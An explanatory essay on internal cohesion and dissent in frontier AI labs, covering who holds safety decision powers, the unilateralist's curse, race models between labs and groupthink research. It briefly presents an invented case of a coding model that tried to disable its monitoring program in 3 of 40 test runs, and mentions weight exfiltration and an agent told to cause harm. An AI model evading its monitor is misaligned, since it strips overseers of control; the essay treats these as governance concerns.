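# Internal cohesion in AI labs and the safe handling of powerful systems

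## What does internal cohesion mean in an organisation that builds advanced AI?

Internal cohesion is the degree to which an organisation's members hold together and pursue a common purpose. Social scientists have studied it since at least the 1930s, in families, schools, military units and sports teams. It matters for AI because a few frontier labs, the companies and projects that train the most capable general AI models, make decisions that could affect a great many people outside them. These labs, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, regularly make safety decisions about whether to train, test, deploy, release, pause or withdraw a system, and whether to change its safeguards. People inside the labs disagree about these decisions, sometimes bitterly. A united lab is not obviously safer than a divided one, because its staff can carry out a precaution quickly but can also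 make a mistake together.

### From staying in a group to sharing its purpose

The psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues, who studied friendships among the residents of housing blocks, defined cohesion in 1950 as "the total field of forces which act on members to remain in the group". *Social Cohesion* (Friedkin, 2004) treats this as the classical starting point of a literature that later produced competing definitions. The definition is too wide for judging a lab, because it covers salary, prestige and the lack of anywhere better to go as well as friendship. An engineer who has come to dislike her company's direction, but stays until her shares vest, feels strong forces to remain, yet her staying doesn't show that the company is united.

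Critics soon distinguished two kinds of cohesion. Gross and Martin argued in 1952 that a group can hold together because its members like one another, or because membership gets them something they could not get alone. Tziner takes up their argument in *Differential Effects of Group Cohesiveness Types* (1982), giving the example of an army high command whose members may value their places in it without much liking one another. His evidence came from a 1951 experiment by Back, who built groups on liking, on the task or on prestige. Correlations between Back's three indices of cohesion ranged from 0.69 to −0.37, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they measure a single thing. More cohesive groups talked for longer than less cohesive ones when they were built on liking (449 seconds on average, against 412.5), but for less time when they were built on the task (321 seconds, against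 415.5). These are old laboratory data on people discussing stories they had written about pictures, and Tziner reinterpreted them three decades later with a theory already in mind, so they offer only limited evidence that the two kinds of cohesion are distinct.

The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) defines social cohesion as emotional bonding, with trust, respect and camaraderie, and task cohesion as a shared commitment to the team's mission. Gross and Martin, whose division was slightly different, were thinking of what each member personally gains from the group. An engineer who stays only for her shares has that kind of tie but no task cohesion. Task cohesion is the useful notion for a lab, because safety decisions depend on what people are trying to achieve together.

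Neither kind of cohesion requires a small company where everyone is friends. Friedkin points out that a large group with many specialised parts can be cohesive if chains of positive ties, even weak ones, connect its members. A lab of several thousand people can therefore be cohesive even if most of them have never met.

Cohesion is different from agreement, obedience, loyalty to a leader and secrecy, though talk about AI companies often confuses them. Researchers have sometimes equated cohesion with agreement about a group's purpose, and Friedkin describes work that measured it by how uniform members' opinions were. Under that measure, a cohesive lab has little dissent by definition, where dissent means open disagreement by an insider with a decision or a prevailing view. Yet two researchers can want the same outcome and disagree about whether a given model endangers it. Obedience is also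 a poor sign of cohesion, because coercion can keep a group's membership stable even when no member feels attracted to the group. The sociologist Talcott Parsons distinguished loyalty to persons from loyalty to a collectivity. Staff who would follow a chief executive to a new company are loyal to a person, and their lab might not survive that person's departure.

Secrecy can work against cohesion. Anthropic's security plans from October 2024, which are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), include dividing sensitive information into compartments. There are good reasons for this, but people who aren't allowed to discuss their work with other teams have fewer chances to learn that they share a purpose.

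A faction is a lasting subgroup that acts together against other subgroups over goals, risk or power. Factions are often cohesive. *The Role of Cohesion and Productivity Norms in Performance and Social Effectiveness* applies the concept of cohesion to informal subgroups as well as whole work groups. A lab can have cohesive factions without being cohesive as a whole, as when it consists of two tight-knit camps that barely cooperate.

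Safety culture is the set of shared norms, attitudes and habits that shape how people notice, report and control risks. It shows in everyday conduct, such as whether an engineer reports an odd test result and how her manager responds. A good safety culture includes psychological safety, the shared belief that members can raise problems without being punished or humiliated. Cohesion concerns whether people stay united and for what purpose, so a lab can be strongly united around speed and still be careless about danger.

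### Who takes safety decisions

Two powers matter in any safety decision. The power to proceed is the ability of a person or group to take a step without the others' consent, and the power to halt is the ability to stop a step the others want. Company documents formally assign both.

The board of directors has the most formal authority but usually the least contact with the models. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board selects and oversees the chief executive, who works with the other executives to hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic also has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove some of the board's members, eventually a majority. A lab inside a larger company also answers to its parent, as Google DeepMind does to Alphabet.

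At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Jay Peters of The Verge (2024) reported that this committee has authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. So the advisers who know the tests best can only make recommendations, and leadership can proceed against their advice unless the board or its committee stops it. These details may have changed, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing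 another version of the framework in August 2026.

Anthropic's Trust gained more say in 2026, mostly over information. Since April it can request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and it can approve or refuse the reviewers Anthropic selects. It has a stronger power when Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. Both the board and the Trust must approve that reasoning, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

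All these powers depend on the information that reaches the people who hold them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns that managers at each level have incentives to report good news, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the information about risk. The paper draws on practice in other industries and proposes the remedies used there: a named owner for each risk, a chief risk officer who runs the process without making the risk decisions, and auditors who are not subject to the team's peer pressure.

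If they are right about the filtering, research leads hold more power than the documents give them. They typically choose which tests to run first, how long to keep looking for a problem and how to describe an ambiguous result. By the time a question reaches the chief executive, those choices have narrowed the possible answers. Research staff have no vote on a release, but they often know things that nobody above them knows, and they can refuse a task, report a breach or resign. Anthropic has a channel for reporting breaches of its safety policy and a rule against retaliation. In early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

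Technical access also gives people power that does not appear on an organisation chart. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers whose systems can automate AI research limit what any insider, including the chief executive, can do with internal models. The worry is that one person with enough access could act without asking anyone.

Companies also reassign people while the formal structure stays the same. Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had divided the duties of its Preparedness team, which worked on extreme scenarios, among existing groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the change as a deeper integration of research, safety and model development. An outsider could not tell from the framework whether the change strengthened or weakened the advice that leadership receives.

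### Where a lab can split

The deepest division is over the mission. Some people join a lab to make AI safe, others to build a great product, do science or keep their country ahead. They can work together for years, until they face a decision where they have to choose between those aims.

People who agree on a lab's mission can still disagree about how dangerous its technology is. They can also disagree about how fast to develop it, which is a separate question, although the two disagreements often occur together. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Two employees who both put the chance of catastrophe at, say, 10 per cent can disagree about that argument. One accepts it and wants to continue, while the other thinks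 every lab could use it to justify continuing, and wants to stop.

Commercial and military uses of AI raise the question of whom the lab should serve. An employee may consider a model safe enough to release but refuse to help an army use it, while a colleague sees that work as part of the lab's mission. Personal rivalries can arise without any disagreement about AI, but the people involved may present a dispute over who runs a team as a dispute about risk.

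The National Academies' survey of team research distinguishes task conflict, over the content of the work, from relationship conflict, over personal friction, and process conflict, over procedures and roles. Real disputes in a lab will mix the three, but an invented case can help keep them apart. In this case, a lab has finished a model that writes software, and in 3 of 40 test runs the model tried to disable the program that was monitoring it. The head of testing wants to wait a month. The product lead wants to release now with a tighter monitor, because the monitor caught all three attempts. The lab is cohesive even though they disagree about the risk. Both came to the lab to make such systems useful without letting them escape control, and they show each other their data and agree on a further test whose result both will accept.

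In a lab with the same test log but different people, the product lead thinks the lab exists to win its market, while the head of testing thinks it exists to keep dangerous systems off the market. The product lead says the three runs are trivial, but the head of testing finds them alarming. Neither expects another test to change the other's mind, so she keeps her early data from his team, and he takes the matter to the chief executive while she is away. They disagree about both the lab's purpose and the risk, and whoever makes the decision will now have less of the evidence.

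### What can anyone measure?

Researchers usually measure cohesion by giving members questionnaires. One in the National Academies' survey has six items, three on personal bonds and three on the task, each rated from 1 to 7. The Group Environment Questionnaire, which UC San Diego's *Team Cohesion* lists among the key instruments, has 18 items and began in sport. Other studies count how many people leave, or map who consults whom. Such a map can show how few people would have to leave for a safety team to lose all contact with the people who train the models.

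Each method is hard to apply to a frontier lab. In *Measuring Team Cohesion*, Salas, Grossman and colleagues (2015) found that researchers rarely measure cohesion more than once in a team's life, and that large, changing organisations complicate the measurement. An average score also hides factions, since members of two hostile camps may each report warm feelings about "the team". Turnover is ambiguous because people also leave for money, for a rival's project or out of exhaustion. When dissenters leave, those who remain agree more, so a bitter split can look like growing unity a year later.

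The larger obstacle is access, because a lab has little reason to publish a staff survey or a map of who talks to whom, and confidentiality agreements cover much of the rest. The official documents available to outsiders mostly record outcomes. In 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and gave its reasons, but the disclosure doesn't show whether anyone inside had objected. Evidence about relations among the staff comes mainly from resignations, leaks, open letters and anonymous interviews.

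Nearly all of that evidence comes from conflict. Imagine a lab that settles 100 contested safety decisions in a year. In 95 of them, people argue and then accept the result, which leaves no public trace. In each of the other five, one person ends up furious, and two of those five people talk to a reporter. A newspaper reader hears only about those two disputes and may conclude that disagreements at the lab always end badly. The reader doesn't hear about the three furious people who kept quiet, perhaps because they had unvested shares or wanted to work again in a small industry. Press accounts can thus exaggerate the share of disputes that end badly while undercounting the people who are unhappy.

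Cohesion is hardest to judge when comparing labs. A lab whose employees sign open letters may be more divided than a competitor whose employees stay silent, or its employees may be less afraid of their managers, and an outsider cannot tell which from the letters alone.

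## How can division or unity change a safety decision?

How division affects a safety decision depends on whether each faction can act alone or block the other. If two camps argue over a release until the chief executive decides, the lab loses some time. If either camp can release the model without the other's agreement, the same argument could end in a disaster. If either can block the other, the lab may be unable to act at all, even to take a precaution.

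### Harms from division and harms from unity

The most direct harm comes from a faction or a single person acting alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that one person releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards is enough to cause a loss of control. Early attempts failed, including ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed to cause harm. But lab staff have access to much stronger models than hobbyists do, sometimes before safeguards are added.

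An employee who believes that secrecy is wrong could also copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, out of the lab. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), frontier models are small enough that a dangerous one could very likely run on a computer cluster that nobody monitors. Even if only a few people received the file, authorities would find it extremely hard to verify that none of them had passed it on. Knowledge of how to build such a model can leak even more easily, because an employee can share it in conversation.

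A less visible harm is that people withhold information, as the head of testing did when she kept her data from the product team in the divided lab imagined earlier. Distrust can also block an urgent pause. Suppose a model already in use starts helping people break into company networks, and the heads of research and product must both agree before engineers withdraw it. If the two have fought for a year, the head of product may see the head of research's request as another attack on his launch. People who lose such fights may also leave and found a rival lab that releases its own models.

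A united lab avoids most of this but has its own problems. People who trained under the same mentors, use the same tests and badly want the project to succeed will tend to miss the same things. They may keep doubts to themselves for the sake of their colleagues, a tendency that psychologists call groupthink in its extreme form. They will also carry out a bad order as efficiently as a good one. If the chief executive tells a loyal team to switch off a monitor to keep a launch on schedule, they may do it within hours. In a divided lab, someone might refuse or ask for the order in writing, and the delay would give people a chance to notice the mistake.

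### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take a step that affects everybody. All of them want the common good, and each acts on their own estimate of whether the step would serve it. The group will take harmful steps too often, because one member who overestimates the benefits is enough to cause one. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't.

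If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step to be good, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten careful teams in a lab each examine a model that is unsafe to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If any team can release the model by itself, the lab avoids a wrong release only if all ten teams judge correctly. The probability of that is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of a wrong release is about 40 per cent. A lab that faced five such models in a year would have a more than 90 per cent chance of making at least one wrong release.

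If all ten teams must approve a release, a dangerous system gets out only when all ten are wrong. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. But if all ten teams rely on the same tests, a danger that those tests miss will get past every team. The lab has then in effect made only one judgement, and the chance of a wrong release is 5 per cent.

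| Who must agree to a release | Chance of a wrong release, independent errors | Chance of a wrong release, one shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 40% | 5% |
| Six teams of the ten | about 0.0003% | 5% |
| All ten teams | almost nil | 5% |

Shared judgement therefore makes a lab much safer when any team can go ahead alone, but much less safe when every team must agree. Real labs fall between the two columns. If the teams shared one judgement on half of all models and judged independently on the other half, the chance of a wrong release would be about 23 per cent under the loosest rule and 2.5 per cent under the strictest. Even a moderate amount of shared error removes most of the protection of a unanimity rule.

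The unilateralist's curse is worst for close calls. Bostrom and colleagues consider a harmful step whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, with people's errors in judging it following a bell curve. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the step beneficial. If any one of four people can act alone, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent. For a step twice as harmful, the same formula gives about 9 per cent. A lab's staff are less likely to disagree about a model that is obviously dangerous than about one that might be acceptable, so the power to proceed alone does the most damage in the cases they dispute.

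### When any team can halt

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can prevent an action that the others want. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this power over its resolutions. If every team in the ten-team lab holds a veto and has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model, the teams will block about 40 per cent of safe releases.

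When a unanimity rule blocks a commercial product, the only harm may be delay and lost sales. But the rule could also block a protective step, such as adding a stronger monitor, withdrawing a model already in use or warning a government about a theft. If all ten teams must consent, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the measure unnecessary, they will block it about 40 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity seems cautious when the proposal is to release something, but it can also leave a dangerous model running.

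A lab could allow any team to pause a model but require wider agreement to restart it. The lab would then have to accept some false alarms, which would disrupt little if a pause lasts an afternoon but a lot if each one takes a month to lift.

One remedy is to change who holds which power, but Bostrom and colleagues focus more on how people should behave when they can already act alone. They recommend that people first share their data and reasoning, if it is safe to do so. If they still disagree, each person can allow for the fact that their decision to act only matters when everyone else has decided against acting. In one version of the model, the value of the step and the errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can take the step, they should go ahead whenever they estimate its value to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and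 to 1 with four.

Few people can do that calculation about a real decision, so the paper also proposes deferring to the group. Even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, because it replaces many decision-makers with one, though a majority vote works better. American biologists set a precedent for such restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from different sources, until they had discussed the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

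A vote among those able to take a step can leave out people who could have gained that ability but chose not to because they thought the step was a bad idea. A frontier lab has this problem from the start, since many people who consider its work too dangerous never applied for a job there. Each time a cautious employee resigns, the remaining voters are, on average, slightly more in favour of the next release.

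Whistleblowers present a harder objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the American war in Vietnam, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others, and that a fair vote might have included outsiders. They also concede that more conformity would do harm in a place that already suppresses independent action too strongly. This matters for AI labs, where employees already have strong reasons to keep quiet. The unilateralist's curse gives an employee a strong reason not to publish model weights on her own judgement, but much less reason to keep a worry from the board, which can check the claim and do nothing if it is wrong.

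Acting alone can also benefit others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that if a single state found and shared ways to handle the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend), others would probably adopt them. A research team that publishes a safety technique over its managers' objections may likewise benefit others, provided the technique doesn't also make models more capable.

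### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the ten-team example, the teams don't talk to each other. In a real lab, people try to persuade one another, which may correct errors or spread them. If a security engineer shows the other nine teams a fault they had overlooked, their judgements improve. If a famous research director announces before the meeting that the model is fine, and six teams defer to him, the lab loses six independent judgements. Agreement increases in both cases, so the board can't tell from agreement alone which one happened.

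The example also assumes that everyone votes sincerely. A team might threaten to veto a release to get more computing time. Another might have doubts but vote yes anyway, leaving one of the nine other teams to cast a veto and take the blame for the delay. If every team does this, requiring unanimity produces very little scrutiny.

The most serious omission is unequal knowledge. The ten teams all have the same 5 per cent error rate, whereas in practice three engineers may have read the log that matters while everyone else has read a summary. This affects the advice to correct for being the lone dissenter. If everyone has equally good evidence, a single pessimist facing nine optimists should suspect that she is wrong. But if she has seen something the other nine haven't, deferring to them could suppress the only useful warning. She needs to find out what the others have seen before deciding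 how much weight to give their disagreement, and in a lab full of hostile factions they may not tell her.

### Yudkowsky's conditions for an adequate project

One way to avoid the curse is to give dangerous powers only to people who agree about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) describes a project built roughly on that principle. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, and wrote the document in 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like.

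His first condition is trustworthy command, meaning that the people with legal and practical control of the system, including every board member, must understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The project's leaders and staff must also have a credible commitment to the common good, which for him includes not acting on every idea that seems good to them and putting the aim of not destroying humanity first. The other four conditions are the ability to keep research secret, security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the code, technical leaders who deeply understand alignment, and enough resources to stay a year or more ahead of less careful competitors.

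Yudkowsky's conditions require more than internal cohesion, because members of a cohesive lab can still disagree about risk. He wants everyone on the project to agree with secrecy and to expect alignment to be terribly hard. He also says that a fragile political balance between commanders with moral humility and those without it would not be enough.

His reasoning resembles the unilateralist's curse. He expects a period of at least a year in which the project has a system that it cannot yet safely use for its intended purpose. During that period, someone could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world. If many people can do this, the project's safety depends on the judgement of the least careful among them. A shared view of the danger protects against this, but so would technical controls that prevented any one person from removing the safeguards, and a lab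 with such controls could tolerate more disagreement.

He also doesn't want everyone to obey the top. In an adequate project, the technical leaders may keep a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly tries to publish the AI, and the board accepts this in advance. This lets the technical leaders halt the project against their superiors' wishes. If they did so by mistake, they would destroy years of work, but that is a smaller loss than the one they were guarding against.

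A project that hires only people who share a view of the danger may also hire people with the same blind spots, and approval from ten of them would then be little more of a safeguard than approval from one. Yudkowsky wants a technical lead with almost unlimited influence inside the organisation. He says outsiders would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares to judge whether a project had the right understanding, and admits there are no clear instructions that would let anyone else judge this. He also expects the project's command to keep a single veto over later uses of AGI, and warns that if the commanders had bad values, the loss could be permanent. His document is an informal opinion, and nobody has tested its conditions on a real project. The case for trustworthy command and a common purpose seems logically strong to me, but the case for uniform beliefs about risk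 depends on how many people can act alone.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

When Yudkowsky asked himself how to get a serious project out of OpenAI, his answer was to take the researchers who could pass screening and found a separate organisation. People who lose confidence in a lab have since faced the choice that the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

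Exit (leaving) and voice (objecting from inside) affect each other. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who could leave than to one who has no other job options. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about the problem go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers want slower releases. They need 21 more colleagues for a majority. If 15 of the 30 resign, the remaining 15 need 28 of the other 70, and they have probably lost their most persuasive members.

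Loyalty can keep those critics from leaving, but a very loyal employee may never threaten to leave, and her managers can then hear her objections without acting on them. Hirschman also saw a special difficulty when an organisation produces a public evil, a harm that affects members and non-members alike. Since leaving gives no escape from the harm, a member may stay to prevent something worse, and find it harder to resign as things deteriorate. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe is in this position, because resigning would not protect her from a disaster that her former employer caused.

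Exit, Hirschman's term for leaving an organisation, can take different forms in AI. A researcher who leaves a lab may move to a university, join a government testing body or start a company that trains frontier models, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic. All of these weaken voice, the effort to change the old lab from within, but only the new company also adds another group with the power to proceed with frontier training.

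### When a split adds a competitor

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how adding a competitor affects safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works safely equals the winner's level of precautions. Teams also have a level of enmity, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster).

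In one case of the paper's model, skill varies between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and the model gives no risk of disaster. If one team splits and the three remain on the same terms, the risk is 33 per cent. If the split is bitter and raises everyone's enmity to 1, the risk is 67 per cent. The paper's formula for the risk is 1 − range of skill / (enmity × number of teams). The figures show why it matters how people part, though they are not forecasts. Former colleagues who still trust each other have less reason to cut corners to win.

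Adding a team can reduce the risk in this model. When each team knows only its own skill, the weaker teams are the ones that cut precautions, and having more teams makes a weak one less likely to win. If skill varies between 0 and 4, with enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 3.1 per cent with three. But this happens only when skill matters far more than cutting precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help more.

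Newer research mostly supports the view that extra competitors are dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed. This describes a split reasonably well, at least at first, because the new lab's founders come from the old one. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago (2026) summary that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. People who sincerely fear AI could found another AI lab for the same reason.

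Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts the chance of catastrophe at 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. The levels deserve little weight because Gan fits the model to the 75 per cent figure, which comes from an existing scenario. The chance rises with more labs because each lab bears only a share of the danger its speed creates, and each extra rival is another competitor from whom it can win customers. If every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, labs may slow down when another joins, though total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates.

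A splinter lab might hope to avoid this by being more careful than its parent. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can convincingly commit to safety leads its rivals to slow down too. But according to Gan, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize, and one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them. Founders who promise caution therefore need a way to make that promise believable after they have taken investors' money.

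A lab founded by people who left another will also resemble it, since they learned their methods there. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. They also find that a firm may delay deployment to learn from its rivals' experiments, so competition does not push every firm to deploy early.

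Two labs do not have to race, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and would both lose their future profits in a disaster. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing by both is no longer stable, and they have reason to hold back near the level that safety research can support. Secrecy makes this harder because a firm whose progress is hidden can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's skill, but in their model each team sets its precautions once, so it cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach. Labs make these choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether two of them could slow down together.

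### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against merging Western labs into one, a proposal that looks attractive if extra labs are dangerous. A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, but its internal teams might still race each other, and it could provoke China to speed up. Theft might become harder because there would be fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but the project would attract more serious attacks.

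The main argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. Competing labs have the technical knowledge to recognise each other's malpractice and a commercial reason to expose it. They may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Merging would remove those pressures and make it easier for a few leaders to seize power. Forethought thinks this outweighs the benefits, but calls the question very unclear. It reaches this view partly because its researchers believe regulation could restrain a race between Western companies, and put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher, or regulation much less likely, could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer a single project.

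Merging labs doesn't guarantee higher standards. Yudkowsky argues that if a project that screens its staff thoroughly joins one that relies on confidentiality agreements, the merged project will have some unscreened staff. A careful lab's standards could likewise fall if it took in a careless lab, unless its own leaders kept control of the dangerous work.

A split adds a useful check if the people who leave can still find faults in the old lab's work and make it respond. Former employees who set up an independent testing organisation can do this without training their own frontier model. If they start a competing lab, they may understand the old lab's systems even better, but they also benefit from its delays, so others may discount their warnings.

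A lab can criticise a competitor's release but cannot stop it, so an industry of independent labs resembles the ten teams that can each release a model alone. Forethought suggests requiring projects to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system, which would allow several projects to exist without leaving each free to proceed. That body would need to judge well, and its mistakes would apply to every lab at once.

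## What do studies of groups show about cohesion, conflict and dissent?

In the ten-team example, every team had the same 5 per cent chance of error. In a real group, that chance depends partly on how the members get on, what they tell one another and whether anyone objects. Psychologists have studied these effects since the early 1950s, mostly in small groups of students, athletes, soldiers and employees.

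### Do united groups perform better?

Cohesive groups perform better on average, but not by much. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995), a meta-analysis, pooled 66 tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people. The average correlation between cohesion and performance was 0.25, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of all groups counted as cohesive and half as high performers, a correlation of that size would mean that about 62 of every 100 cohesive groups were high performers, compared with 38 of every 100 others.

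The link was strongest in sports teams, at 0.54. It was 0.23 in military units, 0.20 in other existing groups and 0.16 in groups that researchers put together for a study. Sports teams are a poor guide to an AI lab, because everyone on a team can see the score and agrees on what winning means.

Mullen and Copper also tested whether the link between cohesion and performance was stronger when a study's version of cohesion put more weight on liking, commitment to the task or pride in the group. When they separated the three statistically, only commitment to the task clearly made a difference, and they concluded that managers are unlikely to raise performance by encouraging friendships. Beal and colleagues reanalyzed the evidence with newer methods in 2003 and found instead that all three were independently related to performance. Later reviews have generally found a stronger link for task cohesion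 than for social cohesion.

A group's success may affect its cohesion more than its cohesion affects its success. Seven of the studies measured both cohesion and performance at least twice, between 9 and 270 days apart. Early cohesion had a correlation of 0.25 with later performance, while early performance had a correlation of 0.51 with later cohesion. After adjusting for how far each measure persisted over time, Mullen and Copper estimated the effect of cohesion on performance at 0.08 and the effect of performance on cohesion at 0.36. They advise caution about these estimates, and cohesion does seem to improve performance somewhat, since groups that experimenters had made more cohesive also did better. But a lab that has just released a hugely popular model may feel united mainly because of that success, so the feeling is weak evidence about how the lab will handle its next model.

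It is less clear why cohesion helps. If it helps by smoothing coordination, it should matter most where people depend heavily on each other's work. Mullen and Copper found no significant difference between groups whose tasks required a lot of interaction (0.25) and the rest (0.22). However, *A Meta-Analysis of Cohesion and Performance* (Gully, Devine and Whitney, 1995), which drew on 46 studies, found that interdependence did change the strength of the link, and Beal and colleagues later found a stronger link where teams worked together more intensively. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of joint work, so the disagreement matters for labs.

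Performance in these studies meant either output or a rating by someone outside the group. The equivalent for a lab might be how many good models it ships in a year. A cohesive lab could do well on that measure without being better at noticing danger.

### What is left of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that unity can damage a group's judgement. In groupthink, members want agreement so much that they stop examining the decision. According to *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998), Janis expected groupthink in highly cohesive groups that have cut themselves off from outside experts, search only briefly for information, have a leader who pushes a favoured answer, and face severe stress with little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's. Members then feel invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, stereotype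 their opponents and keep their doubts to themselves. Some members, called "mindguards", shield the others from unwelcome information. The group considers few alternatives and neglects the risks of the one it prefers.

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from four American policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Because he used these cases to develop the theory, they are not an independent test of it, so the later work matters more.

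Esser (1998) reviewed that work in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* and considered a 1992 study by Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous re-examination of the cases. Tetlock's team scored historians' descriptions of how groups behaved in ten decisions and compared the scores with an ideal pattern of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases were groupthink, but found that faults in a group's structure and procedures predicted excessive agreement, while cohesion hardly did. A weakness of this evidence is that the historians knew how each decision turned out and may have described the people behind a fiasco less kindly.

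A reanalysis by McCauley also found that cohesion did not predict groupthink. The best predictors were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted a particular answer, and members with similar backgrounds and views. McCauley also concluded that some members had agreed in public to the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions without being persuaded. A secret ballot might have exposed their doubts, but it would not help a group whose members had all convinced themselves.

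Part of the trouble is that Janis's idea of cohesion is unclear. Raven studied the Watergate cover-up and found that President Nixon's advisers did not much like each other, but were loyal to Nixon and badly wanted to belong to his circle. Janis replied that five of the twelve people Raven counted made the real decisions, and that those five got on well enough. If Raven was right, the danger came from loyalty to a leader, which can exist in a group with very little cohesion.

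Experimenters could vary cohesion directly, for example by comparing groups of friends with groups of strangers. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little support for the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. In one, by Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more than members of cohesive ones. Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled nine experiments and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found weak signs that cohesion lowers quality when it rests on personal liking and the group is large, which may matter in a company where most people joined through friends.

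Leadership had a much more consistent effect than cohesion. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution generally discussed fewer facts and proposed fewer alternatives. In Leana's experiment, groups with a directive leader tended to accept the leader's answer even though their members privately agreed with it less. So the danger of a chief executive opening a release meeting by saying she wants to ship is better documented than the danger of a close-knit safety team.

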